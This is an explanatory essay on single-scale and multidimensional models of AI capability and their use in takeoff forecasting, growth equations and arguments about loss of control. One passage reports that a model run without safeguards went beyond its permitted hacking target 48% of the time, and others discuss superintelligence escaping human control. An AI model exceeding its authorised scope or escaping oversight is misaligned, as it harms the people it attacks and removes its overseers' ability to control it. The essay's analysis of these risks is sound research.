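# Is AI capability one quantity or many? Single-scale and multidimensional models in takeoff and risk analysis

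## The question and the three claims inside it

AI capability is what an AI system can do at full effort and under good conditions. Many people who forecast AI progress, or who judge how dangerous a system might become, describe capability with a single number that rises over time. Others hold that an AI system has many separate abilities, which can change at different rates, and that no single number can represent them. The choice affects estimates of how suddenly AI could overtake people and whether people could keep control of it afterwards.

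The Epoch Capabilities Index is a widely used single-number measure of AI capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits it from models' results on about forty benchmarks (standard tests) and likens it to an IQ score. One reason to combine tests is that models eventually score near the maximum on each one. In November 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. Those scores are too close together to show much difference between the models, but an index based on many tests can still measure further progress. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia, whose dashboard on AI risk plots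 the same index, extends the line to 174 in November 2026 and presents it as capability accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology.

An internal version of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strong systems of 2026, generated the proofs in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. One of the ten shows that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central question in group theory. At the model's launch in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* added a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240. Yet the same model does badly at counting things in pictures. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, asked questions such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.5% of the counting questions correctly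 at least once in three tries. Three people had each solved every question independently before it entered the test.

Both sides of that contrast rest on selected cases. OpenAI chose which results to publish. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead gave the model a fixed list of 68 open problems to work on alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and the model solved 3%. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well. Gaps remain where the selection was milder. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses spatial puzzles chosen for being easy for people and hard to guess, such as dragging a sofa round the corner of a corridor on a screen. People solved 94.1% of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%.

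When models fall short on elementary questions, the problem is often inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% correctly on a single try but had an 83.4% chance of getting four versions of a question right four times running. They also found that the kinds of question people got wrong most often tended to be the ones models got right (a rank correlation of −0.64), though the researchers had written the questions to trip models up. Researchers call such unevenness jaggedness.

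### Some terms

The words "when conditions are good" are an important part of the definition of capability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model on the same games: 62.7% in a set-up where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. A low score can therefore come from the set-up, and a test gives at best a lower bound on capability.

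Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, and it is the measurable side of the system's values. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the public product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. These rates don't measure hacking skill, and GPT-6 Astra is the more skilled hacker of the two.

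Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world. It depends on capability, but also on resources, access and what other actors do. A highly capable program on a computer with no network connection and no users has very little power. Much of the difference between capability and power comes from the deployment context, meaning where people use a system, what it can reach and what they permit it to do.

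Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world speed up sharply. These can happen at different times, since AI could improve quickly for years before much changed outside the laboratories. Recursive self-improvement, the usual explanation for a fast takeoff, is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, constrain or stop AI systems whose actions matter. It can happen because AI systems gain power or because people give up their own.

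### Three claims

Someone can use a capability index modestly, as a summary of test results. In arguments about takeoff and catastrophe it usually carries more, and it helps to take the load apart:

1. The ranking claim: one axis is enough to rank AI systems by capability and to measure the distances between them.
2. The independence claim: a system's position on that axis is independent of its values.
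3. The power claim: that position largely fixes what the system can bring about, whatever the institutions around it and whatever its deployment context.

The ranking claim would hold perfectly if a stronger model could do everything a weaker one could, and more. Within one field, this can be nearly true. *AutoformBench* (2026) reports results for nine models on 341 tasks in formalising advanced mathematics, which means writing it in a language whose proofs a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, and the other eight models together solved only one that it did not. In a typical pair of models, the higher-scoring one missed only two of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved.

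The ranking of two models can change from one field to another. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but trails it by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many disciplines. Which model ranks higher overall depends on how much weight each test gets.

The ranking claim could be false and the other two true, provided that a system's "position" means its whole list of abilities instead of a point on an axis. Suppose one system is a superb hacker but cannot persuade anyone, and another is a superb negotiator but cannot write code. Neither outranks the other. Values could still be independent of ability, because developers could give either system any goals. Ability could also still determine power, because each system could achieve whatever its own abilities allow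 in any society it entered.

The independence claim could fail even if every system fell into one perfect order and rank settled what a system can achieve. The training that raises a system's rank might also make it more careful about limits. Rank would then be evidence about values, and an analyst could no longer vary one while holding the other fixed. The claim would also fail if greater ability brought a greater appetite for resources. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra fits the first, more hopeful case, since the abler model also stayed within its limits. But OpenAI credits its alignment research for the change, which may reflect only that one company worked on ability and alignment at the same time. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is a weaker claim about what is possible. It could be true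 even if ability and values moved together in every system anyone built.

Chess engines show that the power claim can fail while the other two hold. Ratings rank the engines in a single order. A programmer can set an engine of any strength to play for a win, a draw or a loss, so strength does not determine goal. But even the strongest engine cannot affect anything outside the game.

Chess is a narrow field, so a defender of the power claim will want a more general system, such as GPT-6 Astra. Expert testers who ran it without its production safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code inside hardened web browsers. The version that OpenAI launched refuses even to write a demonstration attack. A capability chart shows the model as one point, but its effects differ greatly between the two settings. The defender can answer that safeguards hold only against systems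 too weak to get around them, and that above some level of capability the setting stops mattering. The power claim would then be about very capable systems, and today's models would provide only indirect evidence for or against it.

### Where the picture comes from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the classic statement. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

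Good's definition works without a single axis of ability, because a machine that beats everyone at everything ranks first however the abilities are weighted. His next step, in which that machine designs "even better machines", does need an axis, because a successor might be better in some respects and worse in others. The explosion continues only if each generation improves at designing machines in particular.

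The other two claims also appear in outline in Good's argument. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, which treats intelligence as nearly sufficient for getting things done. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in the extract on the reading site Bookmate, quotes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Docility is a further requirement that intelligence does not supply. Good nevertheless wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

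A passage by the philosopher Bostrom, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), ranks AI capability in levels. The lowest level is that of the AI systems of 2014, far below the human baseline on any reasonable measure of general intellectual ability. Next comes rough parity with that baseline, then parity with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. The highest level is "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond humanity's combined powers. The ranking involves distances as well as an order, because "far below" and "vastly" describe how far apart the levels are. It also puts a single machine and a whole civilisation on the same scale.

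Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this way of thinking, which they call the linear model. It assumes that all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. "Linear" describes the ordering, not the speed of progress, since even a steeply rising curve needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

### Where the picture does its work

The oldest use of a single capability scale is in forecasting takeoff. Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph and asks how fast intelligence grows when a system uses it to produce more intelligence. Later authors wrote equations in which the growth of capability depends on its current level. Such forecasts require the ranking claim, or at least a single quantity that measures skill at AI research.

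It also needs the power claim when it moves from better AI to a transformed world. JS Denain and Anson Ho, researchers who measure AI capability for a living, criticise this step in an essay summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They object that predictions of nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft often rest on advancing AI capability alone, with no serious analysis of how hard such things are to build.

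AI companies also write capability thresholds into their safety policies, which set levels of ability at which stricter precautions apply. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It tightened the model's safeguards and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity automatically. Such a rule needs the ranking claim to hold only within a domain. Hacking skill must be close enough to a single quantity for a threshold on it to make sense. The rule fits poorly with the power claim, because safeguards would achieve little if capability alone determined what a model could do.

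The argument with the highest stakes is that superintelligence would escape human control. In its simplest form, a system far enough above people on a single scale of intelligence would get its way, and its position on that scale would not make its aims humane. This form draws on all three claims, but some of the argument's best-known proponents rely on weaker assumptions. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no and grants that gains in intelligence may not always turn directly into gains in power. It adds that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans still far outclass chimpanzees, and an AI with odd gaps in its abilities could outclass humans in the same way. This version of the argument does not require an exact scale, but it does require a large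 lead in whichever abilities determine whether people can still correct or stop the system. The dispute is then about which abilities those are, and whether AI could pull far ahead in them while lagging in others.

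## How takeoff models use one capability variable

How far AI could surpass people depends partly on how fast it improves once it does AI research itself. Forecasters usually model that improvement with an equation for a single growing quantity. In a simple version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of effort produces a small gain.

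While people do all the work of improving the system, optimization power depends on their number and skill. Once the system does most of that work, optimization power depends on the system's own intelligence, and the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance describes a feedback loop. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, but the loop may still slow down if recalcitrance rises as the easy improvements run out.

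### From the ratio to an equation

To calculate anything, a modeller has to say how effort and difficulty change as the system improves. The usual choice is to make the whole ratio a power of capability:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the overall pace and r sets the strength of the feedback. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how growth depends on r:

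- With r below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises (provided k is positive). At r = ½, for example, A grows roughly with the square of time.
- With r equal to 1, the percentage growth rate is constant, which is exponential growth.
- With r above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A, and the curve shoots up to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote or a singularity.

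Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A curve of this kind could still describe much of AI's rise before some limit slows it, much as exponential growth describes a population well until food runs short.

Most recent models take the exponent from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers:

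dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 62% more progress, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a fixed workforce can deliver by 24%. When β is above zero, a fixed workforce cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to a growing population.

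AI changes the equation because software can do the researchers' work. The amount of AI labour is C times A, where C is the available computing power ("compute") and A now means the amount of research work each unit of compute yields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems, one company would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Doubling A would double that workforce without any more chips.

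Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates when each improvement adds enough workers to more than offset the added difficulty of the next one.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so A initially grows at a rate of 50% a year. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3, and the solution is A = [1 − k(r−1)t]^(−1/(r−1)). A becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens after 1/(k(r−1)) years, or about 6.7 years. Each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and A remains finite at all times.

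After one year, A is 1.72 in the first case and 1.61 in the second, so the two are hard to tell apart. After three years A is 7.3 and 3.7, and after six it is about 2,150 and 10. An observer with a rough measure of A could easily miss the difference while there was still plenty of time to act on it.

### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose A is the number of researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = kA log A, and A eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Among smooth equations, such cases fall in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote.

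The band widens a great deal once a model includes the time that each trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In a smooth equation, each improvement helps with the next one instantly, but in reality developers have to finish and train a better system before it can contribute. Suppose dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. In the smooth version, A reaches infinity after one year. If the loop instead runs once a year, and each run adds A² to A, the values are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after the first four years and more than three million after the fifth. This growth is still very fast, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of finite steps come before it.

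An asymptote therefore needs infinitely many loops in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and A rises without limit. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly to have a finite total. The size of each improvement matters little. Adding 1 to A on every loop is enough for an asymptote if the loops shorten fast enough, and even astronomically large gains per loop are not enough if they don't.

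Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described a loop of the first kind in 1985. In Ord's retelling, AI researchers run on computers and keep doubling the speed of those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. If each doubling must take at least three months, the speed eventually doubles four times a year, which is ordinary exponential growth by a factor of 16 a year.

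Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on how short these loops can get. Some are short, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but they cover a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon stop producing gains on their own. Designing a new generation of chip-making machines, by contrast, takes decades. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. Ord finds it plausible that growth would rise from an exponential at human speed to a much steeper one at machine speed, then level off as the room for improvement shrinks.

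This result does not make a fast takeoff safe or unlikely. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. But the result does weaken the common inference that progress will run away because it is accelerating. Whether progress reaches an asymptote depends on the entire future course of the loop, so returns measured over a few years are evidence but cannot settle the question.

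### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists who try to measure the feedback usually report a different number from the exponent above, though they often call it r too. Their number is the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. In the first example above, the ratio is 1.75 and the exponent is 1.3. In the second, they are 0.71 and 0.8. Both equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is larger, but they are not otherwise interchangeable.

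Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They counted published papers to measure research effort and compared the counts with estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% interval entirely above 1, from about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields extend down to about 0.7 and 0.4.

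Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their estimates rest on little evidence. A count of language-model papers misses ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of modern language models that owes much to computer vision. For the pace of software progress, they had one average growth rate per field instead of a record over time. They also estimated the ratio from OpenAI's spending on compute, its staff numbers and the growth of training efficiency from 2022 to 2025. This method gives a ratio slightly below 1 if the weights on compute and staff add up to 1. If experiments need compute that doesn't grow with the AI workforce, a standard adjustment divides all the estimates by three, bringing them all below 1.

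Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to project how fast AI software would improve. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. This assumes that AI does all the research and that no other bottleneck appears.

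The calculation needs separate values for λ and β, which the data cannot provide. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio is still sound, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both leaves the ratio at 1.39 but lengthens the wait for a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 32. The ratio is therefore better evidence of whether progress would accelerate than of how quickly it would do so.

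Another approach is to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough for AI progress to speed itself up with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their calibration, the loop would be strong enough if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also depends heavily on the single scale, because it assumes that a one-point gain has much the same effect on research anywhere on the index.

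### Forecasts built on a research-speed multiplier

*AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff forecast, does not require a definition of A. Published in April 2025, it describes a race to superintelligence inside a fictional AI company. Its supporting calculation, in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier". If a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5.

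The forecast has four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole research job. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as that person is above the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need for each step without AI help or growth in training compute. They then simulated the step with the multiplier rising along the way.

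| Milestone | Multiplier | Time to next milestone, people only (median) | Time to next milestone, with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

At between 25 and 250 times human speed, nineteen years of human work takes a few months, so more than a century of research fits into about a year. The speed multiplier grows faster than the difficulty of the research, as in the equation when r is above 1.

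Most of the inputs are judgements, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. Their three methods for estimating the second multiplier gave 417, 26 and 24. They set aside 417 because it felt too high and settled on 25. The 26 and 24 drew on small surveys, including one of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their 80% interval for how long the last step would take people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

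The AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecast eight months later with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model separates coding from research taste, which is the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and allows compute to grow. It estimates the date of automated coding mainly by extrapolating time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system can complete at a set success rate). Its main output is still a single trajectory of how much AI speeds up AI research.

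A runaway loop is less likely in the new model. With the old model's median settings, each doubling of the speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. With the new median settings, each would take 20% longer if research taste were the only thing improving. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the old model. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The group inferred this estimate from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. No one has yet measured the research taste of a system that does research alone over many generations.

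### What A stands for, and why modellers keep it

Bostrom's ratio is about intelligence, but most of the later equations are about efficiency. When A is the amount of work per unit of compute, a higher A means more copies of the same worker, or faster ones. Ord suggests calling the result a labour explosion. He argues that it is something of a lower bound, because the AI workforce could also work on making AI more intelligent. But these equations don't model an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little.

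Their estimates of λ and β use yet another quantity, training efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to train a system to a given standard. Gains in training efficiency produce more capable systems rather than more of them, whereas the labour equation is written in terms of the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption understates the feedback if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, and overstates it if intelligence rises much more slowly than efficiency.

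Translating the results back into capability is no more reliable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* allows for efficiency gains of 6 to 16 powers of ten after AI takes over the research, and counts them as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Cunningham and colleagues model efficiency and capability separately, so efficiency can accelerate while capability does not. The AI 2027 multiplier measures the speed of AI research, but the last milestone covers every cognitive task. In the successor model, AI Futures Project describes the step from research ability to general ability as very rough. That step turns a forecast about AI research into a forecast of superintelligence, and it relies on the ranking claim more than any of the equations do. A labour explosion can be described without a scale of intelligence, because it is possible to count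 copies and measure what they cost to run.

Modellers know most of this and still use a single variable, partly because a few lines of algebra can then show where the threshold lies and which quantities determine it. A single variable is also easier to fit. When the record of software progress in a field amounts to one average growth rate, modellers cannot estimate even two exponents from it, and each further variable would add parameters that someone has to guess. Cunningham and colleagues add that a modeller may not need a theory of intelligence at all, if it is possible to measure directly how much a gain in capability speeds up research.

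*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It favours a small model because complex ones, though they can be more accurate, are more sensitive to their assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. In most of its simulations, AI research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, without the superhuman research taste that drives the fastest scenarios.

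An explicit equation also makes a model's assumptions easier to criticize. AI Futures Project found that its earlier model of the years before the superhuman coder had unintentionally assumed that steady growth in software efficiency never gets harder to achieve, which amounts to setting β to zero. Correcting this assumption and an overestimate of how much early AI systems speed up research made the expected arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later.

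## Arguments that intelligence is a profile, and the replies

The growth equations mostly measure how efficiently AI does research, so they leave open whether intelligence itself fits on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose the most ambitious formula for such a scale, defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps them if correct. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

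An agent's universal intelligence is its expected success in every such environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousand times as much as a 30-bit one.

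The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an IQ test, the accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to score well under these weights.

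Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it is useless outside chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K in general.

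### How the weights settle the ranking

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so theorists fix an idealised computer, the reference machine. They usually treat the choice as harmless because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator, so changing machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent in this formula, so a few bits can change an environment's weight by a large factor.

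Suppose one agent has an expected reward of 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, and another agent has the reverse. If the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 5, the maze counts four times as much, and the first agent leads by 0.119 to 0.053 on these two tasks. On a machine that swaps these lengths, the second agent leads by the same margin.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine has a very short program for an environment that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from the favoured agent's behaviour. Similarly, a version of AIXI that is optimal on one machine can score near 0 on another, where the best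 agents score near 1.

Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, and their result does not show that assessments of real AI systems would differ between sensible machines. But they had no definition of a natural machine. An earlier attempt to find one had failed, and requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine still leaves open which machine should be the standard.

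Another of their theorems goes further, showing that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. At the first point where two agents choose differently, some environment gives full reward forever to an agent that makes the second one's choice and nothing to an agent that doesn't. The whole ranking therefore comes from the weights given to the environments, and the case for those weights rests on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

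Google DeepMind researchers still use the theory to describe where AI might be heading. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places AI on a continuum of intelligence that ends with AIXI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would take at most a tenth of the time.

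Genewein and colleagues do not calculate a score for any system, and they say they do not use the measure literally. They think a continuum makes exact thresholds unnecessary. They also accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that real systems can be jagged even if the ideal measure rises smoothly with computing power. The theory defines an end point for the scale but provides no practical way to compare two systems with different strengths.

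### The argument against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence in nearly the same way as Legg and Hutter, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they conclude that no single quantity can measure it without arbitrary choices.

They first argue that "human level", the usual reference point, is a shifting standard. People stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. The standard is also vague about how far a superhuman capacity to absorb text should make up for a weakness elsewhere. And they see little principle behind it. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and it would be just as fair to rate people against dolphins and mark them down for poor echolocation. Genewein and colleagues deal with part of the first problem by specifying the technology of 2010, which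 stops the human standard from rising as people get better tools, but this does not settle how to weigh one ability against another.

A defender of the single scale could drop the human benchmark and count success at all goals in all environments. That would require sorting the goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56, and argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Leike and Hutter's theorems are a precise instance of this problem.

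The argument also needs the premise that abilities are only weakly correlated, because the weights would hardly matter if all abilities rose and fell together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that the correlations are weak. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that human minds are predisposed to many specific operations, and they point to the uneven skills of animal species. Seeing the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, but they doubt that this ability and skill at word puzzles belong to one underlying capacity. Test results can support or undermine the claim that the correlations are weak.

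Even if every premise is true, some systems can still be ranked against each other. Once people agree on a list of abilities, a system that is at least as good on all of them and better on some will rank higher under any positive weights. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of systems can be ranked and others can't. The argument therefore refutes the claim that all systems can be ranked, but not every claim that one system is more capable than another.

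### Savants and strange intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar case in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel's memory for where it has buried its nuts, for instance, is better than a person's.

The philosopher Susan Schneider describes "savant systems", which are far more capable than people in some respects and far less capable in others, and counts today's chatbots among them. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount her argument, a savant system might never go through a stage at which it behaves like a normal person, so anyone who expects that stage as a warning of superintelligence could miss the approach of something very powerful.

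Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence", which they contrast with the "familiar intelligence" of minds like our own. Strangeness here is a relation between two kinds of mind, so human abilities would look just as jagged if an AI system were the standard. Strangeness also affects how to interpret test results. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and make an image classifier mislabel it. If intelligence lay on a single scale, a mistake no person would make might show that the classifier was far below us. On the profile view, it shows only a blind spot, like the ones optical illusions reveal in people. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score is weak evidence about a model's other abilities.

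They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds have different architectures. This prediction is less secure than the rest of their case, because different architectures make different strengths likely but don't guarantee that any particular human strength will last.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, raised a different objection in 2019. A system can acquire skill through huge amounts of training, so Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently it learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea by counting how many actions a player needs to work out an unfamiliar game. The trade publication R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. The record later rose to 7.8% and then to 30.2%, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable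 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder. By September, GPT-6 Astra's best run used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels it completed. The model used experience efficiently in that run, but it needed a great deal of computation.

Learning efficiency could serve as a single scale, so Chollet's objection is to measuring intelligence by skill rather than to using one number. Measuring it still requires a choice of tasks, and two models can look nearly equal on one test of learning and very far apart on another. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the first generation of the puzzles, against 98.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. On the third generation, it scores 2.55%, against 100% for GPT-6.2. Part of the third-generation gap comes from the test conditions, since GPT-6.2 needed a special set-up to reach 100%, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

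### One profile, several totals

The rule for combining ability scores can change the overall result as much as the choice of weights. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100.

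| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

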